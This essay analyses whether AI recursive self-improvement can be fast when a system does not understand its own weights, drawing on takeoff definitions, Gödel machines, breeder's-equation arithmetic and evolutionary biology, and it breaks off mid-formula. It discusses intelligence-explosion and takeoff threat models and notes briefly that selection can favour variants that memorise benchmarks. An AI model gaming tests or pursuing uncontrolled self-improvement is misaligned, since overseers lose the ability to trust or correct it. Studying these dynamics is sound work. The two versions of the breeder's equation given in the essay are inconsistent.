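# Can an AI improve itself quickly without understanding itself?

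## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a better AI system, either by changing itself or by building its replacement, and the better system then does the same. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and researchers disagree about whether it would last days or years. The speed matters because, as the textbook chapter *Takeoff* explains, developers in a slow takeoff can find a safety problem in one system and repair it before the next, while in a fast one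 they may get only one chance.

One argument for the slow side starts from what an AI knows about itself. An AI that does not understand its own workings, so the argument runs, is in the position of a breeder and not of an engineer. It can copy itself, alter the copies, test them and throw away the worse ones, but it cannot work out beforehand which alteration will help. That takes computing power, which will be in short supply. In steps:

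1. The first AI systems able to work on AI will lack human-level self-understanding. (Self-understanding here means a system's model of how its own parts produce its behaviour, good enough to predict what a given change would do.)
2. Without it, a system can improve only by selection: it makes variants, which are copies of itself with one or more changes, tests them, and keeps some as the starting point for further changes.
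3. Selection takes spare capacity, meaning computing power beyond what the running system needs.
4. Spare capacity will be scarce.
5. So takeoff will be slow.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. The first fails if methods for reading neural networks mature before AI systems become good researchers. The second fails if partial understanding, somewhere between full understanding and blind trial, is useful. For instance, a system might read its test logs and make a decent guess at the fault. The third fails, or nearly fails, for any change that takes almost no time or resources to test.

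Scarcity, the fourth step, may not last even if it holds at the start, because some improvements free up computing capacity. Willison (2026), a software developer, transcribed a November 2026 video for investors in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown explains what the company calls compute multipliers. If a model takes 100 units of computing to train, a fourfold multiplier cuts that to 25 and frees the other 75 for other uses. Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion does not automatically follow, because a few slow rounds with large gains could still be over within months.

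Refuting one step in the argument does not show that takeoff will be fast. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects no fast takeoff, for reasons that have little to do with self-understanding: thousands of similar agents working in parallel repeat one another's ideas, they can automate only a narrow range of research, and people inside companies fight over chips.

### Weights, training runs and scaffolds

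The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. What comes out depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them or more. No programmer picks these numbers. They come from a training run. A training program starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word in passage after passage, and measures how wrong the predictions are with a single number, the loss *L*. For each weight *w* it then works out how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

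*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this very many times on very many chips, and developers usually then train the model further on tasks that a person or another program can grade. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. In January 2026, Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the company was still exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

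A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold of ordinary code, prompts and tools. The scaffold gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes, shows it the results and keeps notes for later. According to Turing Post, an AI newsletter, today's "self-improving" agents mostly improve parts of this scaffold, namely their prompts, tools, memory and code, and not the process that builds the model.

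Developers can read the scaffold and the training program because somebody wrote them in a programming language with a purpose in mind. One line, for example, sets the learning rate. Anyone who has the file of weights can also print any number in it, but nobody gave a particular weight, say 0.0173, a purpose. The training program adjusted it along with all the others because doing so lowered the loss, and did not record what the adjustments jointly achieved. A single weight usually plays a part in many behaviours, and a single behaviour depends on many weights, so having the file is far from enough to understand it.

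In the older picture, a self-improving AI was a program that rewrote its own source code, which is readable. One revision of the entry on such systems at LessWrong, a discussion forum, included the remark that neural networks "may have a much harder time doing so".

### Three levels of self-understanding

An AI could understand itself quite well in one respect and hardly at all in another. It might know its own behaviour, such as which problems it tends to get wrong, how often it loses track of a long task, and how it would answer a certain question. It might know its code and training procedure, such as how many layers the model has, what data it was trained on, and what the scaffold does when a command fails. Or it might know what its weights compute, down to which ones carry out a step of arithmetic and what else would break if someone altered them.

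What an AI can predict depends on which of these it has. Suppose an agent forgets its instructions after a few hours of work. It can learn this from test results, as could any outsider. If it can also read its scaffold, it may well foresee a repair, such as saving the instructions to a file and rereading them every half hour. But if the fault lies in the weights, the agent would need to know what they compute to know which numbers to change. Without that knowledge, it could add more long tasks to the training data, retrain, and see whether the result forgets less. This is reasonable, and experience with other models may suggest that it will work, but the agent would still have to try it to find out.

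So the second step of the argument can be true of an AI's weights and false of its scaffold at the same time. Anyone who claims that an AI "does not understand itself" needs to say which level they mean.

### What "human-level" could mean

The phrase "human-level self-understanding" is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI understands itself as well as people understand themselves. People understand themselves poorly. They predict their own behaviour with middling success, and nobody can tell by introspection how their brain recognises a face or stores a name. An AI with access to its training code and test logs has more information about itself than that. On this reading, the first step of the argument is probably false. Even if it were true, it would not matter much, because ordinary human self-understanding has never enabled anyone to redesign their brain.

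Or it could mean that the AI understands itself as well as expert engineers understand it. The first step is then hard to reconcile with the argument's subject, which is AI systems *able to work on AI*. It is hard to see how a system could do the engineers' job while understanding the material far less well than they do, though AI abilities are uneven, and a system might write excellent training code but judge poorly which experiment should get the chips. A bigger difficulty is that the engineers themselves mostly understand code, training and behaviour. They know rather little about what the weights compute, yet they have kept producing better models. Either improvement without that knowledge can be reasonably fast, or what the engineers do already counts as copying, changing and testing, and there is some truth in both.

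The argument is strongest if self-understanding means knowing what the weights compute as completely as a good programmer knows a program she wrote. The first AI systems that do research will quite plausibly lack that knowledge. But "human-level" is then the wrong word, since no human understands a large model this way. The argument also depends almost entirely on its second step, the claim that a system needs such knowledge to get beyond trial and error.

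"The first AI systems able to work on AI" is also vague. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND Corporation paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Such systems already exist if writing the code is enough, but none has been publicly shown if they must also set the agenda or design their successors.

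### Changing oneself and building a successor

Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, uses the term both for an AI that takes its own files as input and improves them and for an AI that builds an entirely new system. The argument from self-understanding requires distinguishing these two cases.

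Self-modification is a system changing its own code, weights or training procedure. Anthropic gave a fairly clean example in the investor video that Willison transcribed. The company wanted its Claude models to run on AMD chips, the kind of switch that had previously taken dozens of engineers months. It gave the job to Mythos, itself a Claude model. According to Brown, Mythos had Claude running on the new chips in three days with almost no human help. Mythos ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. This is a company's account of its own product just before a share sale. The self-modification was also modest, since Mythos rewrote the code that its family of models runs on and did not redesign what those models had learned. The job required no knowledge of what the weights compute, because new kernels have to do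 the same multiplications as the old ones, and comparing the outputs shows whether they do.

In successor-building, an AI helps to make a new AI system while the running one stays unchanged. Claude does this when it writes code that Anthropic uses to train the next Claude. According to Anthropic figures reported by Salvaggio, by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that the company accepted into its shared codebase, though not all of that code is for training. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with code. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to this, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

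Neither case involves an AI completely rebuilding itself. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that no AI can yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself, although in tests AI has improved pieces of code that control how quickly a model trains.

The distinction matters because building a successor weakens the first two steps of the argument and, if anything, strengthens the third. An AI that builds a successor needs to understand the successor, and its knowledge of itself helps only so far as the two are alike. In a section heading of a 2019 report, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, made the related point that implementing new capabilities "does not require 'self modification'". The builder also stays intact if the attempt fails and can judge the result, whereas a system that botches a change to itself may damage the ability it needs to notice the mistake. But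 a successor with new weights requires a training run, and training runs use most of the computing.

### Slow and fast takeoff

"Slow" has at least two meanings in this debate, and people who use it often misunderstand each other. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Usage has since changed, and the textbook chapter *Takeoff* calls a takeoff slow if it takes months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

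In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. At roughly the recent pace of 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Takeoff would be slow if output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again during 2035. It would be fast if growth stayed near 3% until 2034 and output then doubled within a year.

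AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for historical cases of the fast pattern, in which the economy doubles in some number of years before it has ever doubled in four times as many years. It found two in estimates of past output. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, which is less certain because the records are thin, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when agriculture began.

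The same takeoff can be slow when measured by technical progress and fast when measured by economic effects. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative.

The argument from self-understanding needs a definition of takeoff speed based on elapsed time. Its steps concern how long an AI takes to find improvements and how much computing that takes, not how soon firms would use the results. Even if every step were true, world output could still double in one year without first doubling over four years. The steps also don't support Bostrom's slow takeoff of decades or centuries, which would require a stronger obstacle than a shortage of chips. The argument fits a contrast between a fast takeoff of days to months and a slow one of years or more.

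The conclusion is about a quantity, but the steps leading to it are only that selection uses resources and that those resources are limited, with no amounts given. Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff takes twenty rounds of improvement, one after another. Its length then depends on the generation time, which is the time from proposing a change to having a tested variant that can propose the next one. Takeoff would last about nine months at two weeks a round, and five years at three months a round.

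## Why might fast self-improvement require self-understanding?

A system that can predict which changes will help should need fewer rounds of improvement, because it wastes fewer on changes that don't. This intuition is behind the second step of the argument, and it is older than the phrase "intelligence explosion".

### From Turing to Minsky

Turing (1950) thought that writing a program for an adult mind would take too long. He estimated that sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, provided that they discarded none of their work. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then teaching it. Nobody could expect to get the child program right the first time, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure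 as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent judge should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that will fix it. Only this second advantage requires understanding the machine, since a good test is enough for the first. In current terms, the experimenter replaces blind variation (changes proposed without information about whether they will help) with guided variation, in which partial information shapes the proposals.

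Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though he may predict its behaviour to some extent. People who train language models today are in much the same position.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton". People could then educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Teaching the machine its construction would give it some of the experimenter's knowledge. This kind of self-knowledge is easy to provide, because the designers know what they built and can tell the machine.

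The self-understanding required may also be shallow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected such a machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry, whose behaviour his theory of the brain would only partly explain. Its designers might not need to know in detail how it handles meaning, because the network would mostly handle that itself if they chose the right parameters. They would find these by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. Good also mentioned a route that requires almost no insight. A machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

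Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that to improve itself substantially a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. With a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving to itself, and "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. Scientific American reprinted the passage in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes a further line in which the machine "improves both itself and its model of itself". This suggests a loop in which a better model leads to better changes, and the improved machine can then build an even better model.

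Minsky's standard for self-understanding is low, however. An agent that reads the log of a failed task and correctly concludes that it ran out of memory arguably has a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving. Of his conditions, selection requires only the second, recognising an improvement. So Minsky supports the view that some self-understanding matters, but not that a system must know what its weights compute.

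### Seed AI and the 2008 debate

In a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: seed AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a seed AI, a term he said he had invented, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent had asked how anyone would make a program "understand", and what Yudkowsky meant by the word. Yudkowsky replied with a link to part of his design document. The question was a good one, because a program can have full access to its code and be able to change it correctly, yet improve itself only a little.

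An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, illustrates why self-understanding might be needed. Yampolskiy suggests that if a compiler were run on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that the gains would reach zero after a few more passes. The compiler can read all of its own code, but it has a fixed set of optimisation techniques, and running it on itself adds no new ones.

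Yudkowsky had something more open-ended in mind, which he defended in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In one of them, Yudkowsky imagines giving an AI the task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so although the task looks like an ordinary programming problem, the AI can install the solution and approach the next problem with a better memory.

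He compared the effect to compound interest. Let *y* be the system's ability and *m* a constant. If outside engineers do the improving at a steady pace, ability grows along a straight line. If the system does the improving, at a rate proportional to its own ability, growth is exponential:

d*y*/d*t* = *m*, so *y* = *y*₀ + *mt*

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so *y* = *y*₀ · e^(*mt*)

If both systems start with an ability of 1 and *m* is 0.1 per month, the first reaches 7 after five years and the second reaches about 400.

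The second equation has no term for understanding. It would also hold for a process that made blind changes and tested them, as long as the speed of testing grew in proportion to ability. Understanding would affect the size of *m* and whether *m* holds steady once the easy improvements have run out, unlike the compiler's *m*, which falls to zero almost at once.

Hanson doubted that good insight into one's own tools leads to runaway improvement. He imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps a set of mutually improving tools to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart understood in detail what such tools would look like, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s,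 and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving tools. According to Hanson, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and a large community of builders and users usually supplies the small ones.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. The distinction is fair, since the mouse did not change Engelbart's brain. But Hanson's point about small insights still holds, and that point weakens the case that fast self-improvement requires self-understanding. If progress consists mostly of small discoveries made through use, even a system that understood itself well would have to try many things, so one that understood itself poorly would be less far behind.

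### A machine that proves its changes first

An AI with complete self-understanding might be able to improve itself without trial and error. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked out what this would involve. His machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

1. The machine runs a program, *p*. One part of *p* acts in the world, using any ordinary learning algorithm to begin with, and another part searches for proofs.
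2. A utility function, *u*, defines what counts as better. In the typical case it is the total reward that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life at time *T*:

   *u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ Σ *r*(τ) | *s*, *Env* ], summed over τ from now to *T*

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, and *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ. E is an average over the ways the environment might respond.
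3. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial program, the utility function, the resources each computation uses and whatever the designers know about the environment. These axioms are the machine's self-understanding, which is as complete as it could be.
4. The proof searcher produces pairs of a candidate rewriting program and a proof. It extends a proof only by steps that cannot introduce a false statement. It stops when it has proved that rewriting now gives a higher *u* than leaving *p* as it is.
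5. The machine then runs the rewriting program, which may replace any part of *p*, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in the fourth step is demanding because the value of keeping *p* includes the chance that further searching will find a better rewrite. A proof therefore has to show that waiting is not worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber can call the resulting change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

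He also states the limits. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some good changes. A realistic machine must also ignore every change whose benefit it cannot prove in the time and memory available. In practice, that rules out almost every change AI developers make. To raise the learning rate used in training, for example, the machine would have to prove that the resulting model will, on average, earn more reward from people who use it next year. Nobody has axioms about users from which that follows. Even if the only goal were a score on a fixed test, no known theory predicts a large model's score from its learning rate. The proof would have to work through the training calculation number by number, which would amount to running the experiment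 with more computation.

Some changes are easier to handle, such as replacing a routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. For the rest, the time needed for a blind search through proofs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches more efficiently by trying short programs that generate proofs, but Yampolskiy still classes it with exhaustive search methods that are infeasible in practice. As an alternative, he describes a system with enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. Later systems have taken this approach, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses test results instead of proofs.

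Testing cannot give the same guarantee. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of what testing lacks. A teacher answers yes or no according to a hidden rule about the last three binary digits of a number. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers no, yes and yes. These answers fit both "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and "the third digit from the end is 1", but the two rules give different answers for the number 1. A learner that knew what form the rule takes could work out the answer for 6 from the first two answers, and would ask about 1 instead.

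Lu then ran simulations with larger rules of this kind, built from 8, 12 or 16 features. In the hardest condition, 99% of the examples came from a narrow subset of the possible inputs. A learner that couldn't choose its examples and had to reach certainty finished in under 5% of runs. A learner that was allowed an error rate of up to 2% finished in about 91% of runs, with an average error of about 0.3%, but it needed many extra answers from the teacher to check itself. A learner that knew the structure of the rule and chose its own questions reached certainty in every run, after 8 to 16 questions.

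The rules are toy examples and the teacher never makes mistakes, but in this setting structural knowledge made learning much more efficient and made certainty possible. Without it, the learner could still get very nearly the right answer. Lu also proves that no general procedure can extract the structural knowledge needed for certainty from arbitrary programs, but adds that this sets no upper limit on practical improvement.

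### Is code easier to edit than a brain?

Even without proofs, an AI might be easier to edit than a human brain, but that doesn't mean an advanced AI would improve itself easily. Programmers change code routinely, whereas surgeons can't operate on a brain to give someone a better memory.

Today's programs may be a poor guide to how easily an advanced AI could edit itself. In purely physical terms, rearranging a hard disk is not obviously simpler than rearranging a brain. Code is easy to edit because programmers have built layers of abstraction between the hardware and their own thinking. They can write an instruction to sort a list, and other programs translate it into thousands of operations on the chip. Perhaps people could build such layers only because the programs were simple compared with the minds writing them. An AI trying to edit something as complex as itself might not have such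 layers to help it. Minsky noticed in 1966 that the programs of his day could only improve programs much simpler than themselves.

A large neural network is closer in size to a brain than to an ordinary program. It is probably easier to understand than a brain, because people wrote the training procedure and know what it rewards. But people can know how something develops without knowing how to alter it afterwards. Psychologists and geneticists have learned a good deal about how children grow up, but they cannot use that knowledge to make a chosen change in an adult's brain. Similarly, an AI could have a full description of its training and still not know which weights to change to improve itself.

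An AI's clearest advantage over a human who wants to become cleverer is that it can copy itself exactly. It could run many altered copies and compare them. It could also adjust settings such as the learning rate and retrain, without looking inside the result. Training a model takes far less time than trying out a new upbringing on a child, which takes about twenty years. Some abilities may still be slow to test because the feedback has to come from the outside world, but for the rest the AI's advantage is large.

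All of this helps a breeder at least as much as an engineer. So AI systems may well improve because software is easy to edit, but much of that ease comes from being able to copy software with little effort and test it quickly, which doesn't depend on self-understanding.

### Can a mind understand itself well enough?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a more basic doubt in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. A mind may be unable to understand itself well enough to improve itself. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, since a more intelligent mind may also be harder to understand.

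Hall (2007) raises a similar worry in *Self-improving AI*, saying that chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. He also reports that many AI researchers had come to regard unlimited self-improvement as a "bootstrap fallacy", after decades of learning programs that started well and then stalled. Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the hoped-for kind of learning, stalled too.

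Hall nevertheless reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the scientific community is a better comparison than the individual. Each scientist has limited memory and a limited lifespan, but science as a whole has no obvious limit to what it can learn. He argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates a whole community. This answers much of Chiang's worry. An engineer can improve a processor without understanding all of it, because she can work on one part and rely on colleagues for the others.

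Dividing up the work is harder when the parts are as entangled as the weights of a neural network. A thousand specialists might each study a piece and still be unable, even together, to predict what a change would do. Chiang could therefore be right about knowledge of the weights, but that would stop an AI from improving only if improvement requires such knowledge.

### Progress without knowing what the weights compute

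The history of neural networks suggests that fast self-improvement doesn't require an AI to understand how it works. Human teams took language models from a research curiosity to widely used products in less than a decade without understanding how the models worked.

A short 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer of Google, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, is unusually candid about this. The Transformer is the design behind most language models. Many of its layers take a list of numbers *x*, multiply it by a matrix of weights, apply a simple function *f* to each result, and multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced the first part of this with the product of two terms, so that one could turn the other up or down:

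ordinary layer: *f*(*xW*₁) *W*₂

gated layer: (*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *W*₂

The sign ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. Shazeer tried several functions *f*, shrinking the matrices so that all the versions had about the same size and used about the same amount of computation. After training, some of the gated versions did better. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Later models, including Meta's Llama, adopted one of his variants anyway.

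Shazeer had good reason to try a gated layer, because other researchers had already had some success with gates in neural networks. He also knew how to keep the comparison fair, and he tested a handful of designs instead of thousands. But he could not have predicted which version would win, or explained afterwards why it did. This is guided variation followed by selection, done by someone who understands the code well but barely understands the weights.

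Someone who thinks self-understanding is required could reasonably reply that human progress in AI took years, thousands of researchers and an enormous amount of computing, as one would expect from trial and error. People have improved neural networks without understanding their weights, and quickly by the standards of most technologies, but that does not show that an AI could do the same in weeks. An AI could cut the time spent writing code and waiting for colleagues. The rest of those years went on training runs, which would take an AI just as long unless it found a way to train with less computing.

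Better understanding would reduce the number of wasted trials. A puzzle in Turing's 1950 paper illustrates this, although he used it to argue for including a random element in learning machines. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and counts upwards reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. Someone who picks numbers at random, without keeping a record, needs about 150 tries on average. But someone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square tries 64, which fails, and then 81. Compared with counting, this insight cuts the failures from thirty to one, although it doesn't reveal the answer or remove the need to check.

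The saving hardly matters in the puzzle, where each try only involves adding up digits, but it matters a great deal when each try is a training run. The saving is also much larger when several things have to change together. Suppose an improvement needs three specific changes, each one of a hundred possibilities and useless without the other two. Blind variation would need about a million attempts on average, while a system that understood enough to narrow each choice to five candidates would need about 125. If an attempt takes a day, only the second system could realistically find the improvement. Shazeer's change, by contrast, helped on its own. A system with little understanding of itself can still find improvements like that, but it takes longer and goes through more failed runs.

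## How fast can copying and selection work without understanding?

Animal breeders have a formula for the gain they can expect from one round of selection, and it applies equally well to an AI that tests variants of itself:

gain = *i* × *h* × σ

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of true quality among the variants, a measure of how much they really differ.
- *i*, the selection intensity, is how far the chosen variants' test scores lie above the average score, counted in standard deviations of the scores.
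- *h* is the square root of the test's reliability. The reliability, *h*², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from luck.

The gain is the amount by which the chosen variants' average true quality exceeds that of the whole batch. One form of the breeder's equation gives this gain as *i* × *h*² × *σ*, where *i* is the selection intensity and *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores. In breeding, *h*² usually stands for the heritability of a trait such as milk yield; here it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true quality. An AI that uses its spare capacity to make more variants raises only *i*.

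### The best of ten thousand

Suppose that the test is perfect, so that *h* is 1, and that quality follows a bell curve. The best variant then has the following lead over the average one:

| Variants tested | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Going from 10 copies to 10,000 takes a thousand times as much testing but multiplies the gain by only 2.5. The gain grows slowly because very good variants are rare. On a bell curve, about one variant in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, and about one in 31,600 is more than four above.

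Extra copies help more if gains don't follow a bell curve and a few possible changes are worth far more than all the others, because each copy is another chance to find one of those changes. For instance, if the share of variants with a gain above *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*², the best gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so a thousand times as many copies multiplies it by about 32. AI research does seem to contain a few changes like that, and the Transformer is an obvious candidate. But the Transformer was a redesign of a whole network, and random edits are very unlikely to produce one.

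The equation also overstates the gain from blind variation, because it measures the gain from the average variant rather than from the system the AI copied. A breeder's calves are on average about as good as their parents, but a random change to a working program usually makes it worse. If random changes lower quality by 2σ on average, the best of 10 variants will typically be worse than the original, and the best of 100 will be only about 0.5σ better. The AI can keep the original when every variant is worse, but it will have used up those tests without improving.

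### When the winner was partly lucky

Luck usually affects an AI system's test score. A model may happen to know the answers to this month's questions, or a training run may start from lucky random weights. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects real differences, *h*² is 0.25 and *h* is 0.5, so the gain from choosing the best of 1,000 falls from 3.24σ to 1.62σ. On average, three quarters of the winner's apparent lead is luck and disappears on a retest.

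Repeating the test helps. If luck varies independently from one run to the next, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of

*k* · *h*² / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *h*²)

When a test is noisy, an AI can gain more by testing fewer variants several times each. In the example, running the test ten times on each variant raises the reliability from 0.25 to 0.77. An AI that can run 1,000 tests could therefore make 100 variants and test each ten times, for a gain of 2.20σ, about a third more than it would get by testing 1,000 variants once each.

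Repeating a test doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. If variants can score well by memorising a benchmark's answers, ten runs will identify the best memoriser more reliably than one.

### Ten rounds of a hundred

The AI could also split its 1,000 tests over several rounds, starting each round from the previous winner. With a perfect test, ten rounds of 100 give a gain of 10 × 2.51, or about 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for testing all 1,000 at once. This assumes that each round produces new variation with the same spread as before, centred on the latest winner.

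The difference is so large because each round starts from a better system, whereas extra copies in a single round all start from the same one. But ten rounds take ten times as long. If a test takes a week, the single round gives 3.24 standard deviations after one week, and the ten rounds give 25 after ten weeks. Extra copies therefore help most when time is short, because the AI can run them side by side but must run the rounds one after another.

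The assumption of fresh variation doesn't hold forever. Breeders who select for the same trait year after year eventually reach a selection limit, where progress stops, often because they have used up the useful genetic differences in the herd. Microbes keep producing new mutations, so they don't run out in the same way, but the mutations become less beneficial. In the experiments with bacteria, fungi and viruses reviewed in *Evolution of resistance under alternative models of selective interference*, mutations consistently helped more when they came early in a series of improvements than when they came late.

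The best-known case is an experiment on populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. According to *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, fitness has followed a slow power law, growing in proportion to a small power of time. With a power of 0.1, for example, each doubling of fitness would take about a thousand times as long as the one before. Fitness on such a curve has no upper limit, but it eventually rises so slowly that the curve is hard to distinguish from one that has levelled off.

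Even if each round brings only 80% of the gain of the previous one, ten rounds of 100 copies still add up to about 11 standard deviations, more than three times the gain from selecting once from 1,000 copies.

### Why large populations waste their discoveries

Biologists have worked out what happens when a population grows and evolution is free to run for many generations. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, studied organisms that reproduce without sex, so that each inherits everything from a single parent. In a small population, the speed of evolution *v*, measured as the rise in average fitness per generation, is

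*v* = *N* · *U* · *s*²

Suppose a population has *N* individuals, and each has a chance *U* per generation of acquiring a useful mutation with advantage *s*. Useful mutations then appear at a rate of *NU* per generation. Most die out by chance while they are still rare, and only a fraction of about *s* survive. Each survivor raises fitness by *s*, so fitness rises by about *NUs*² per generation. In this range, doubling the number of individuals doubles the speed.

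Speed stops growing in proportion to population size *N* once useful mutations arrive faster than they can spread. With a mutation rate *U* of one in a million and an advantage *s* of 2%, a population of 10,000 produces a successful mutation about once in 5,000 generations. That mutation takes about 265 generations to spread, so it usually finishes before the next one appears. A population of 100 million produces two successful mutations in every generation. Each would need more than 700 generations to spread, and well over a thousand others appear in that time. Two mutations in separate family lines cannot both take over, because no individual can inherit from both lines, so nearly all of them are lost. Desai and Fisher found that in populations this large, speed grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

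Organisms can avoid some of this waste by exchanging genes, or recombining. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* reports that mutations in one *E. coli* gene gave bacteria an advantage of about 9.4% over their ancestors but substantially less over other bacteria living at the same time. The others had evidently acquired useful mutations of their own. Recombination can bring both sets of mutations together in one descendant.

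An AI that keeps one winner per round and deletes the rest evolves asexually, with no way to combine changes from different versions. Deleting the runner-up may therefore discard a different and equally useful change. With code, this loss is often easy to avoid, because a programmer or a program can merge two edits to different parts. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that AI developers share improvements across family lines all the time, which makes AI development a poor fit for the standard picture of evolution.

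### How much selection can store

The limits can also be expressed in bits, where one bit is the information needed to cut the possibilities in half. Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Going from 16 to two means halving three times, so selection has supplied at most three bits. By the same calculation, keeping the best of 1,000 variants supplies about 10 bits, and ten rounds of keeping the best of 100 supply about 66. That is enough to store eight letters of ordinary computer text, whereas a model with a billion weights contains billions of bits.

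The physicist David MacKay thought that sex lets a population gain information through selection much faster. In his model, half of the offspring survive each generation. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If sex also recombines the parents' genes, it can gain roughly √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits, so a genome of a million bits could gain about a thousand bits per generation. The model assumes that each gene adds a separate amount to fitness. Real genes often interact, and so do the parts of a neural network, so his figure is optimistic for both.

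Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* · *N* · *C*

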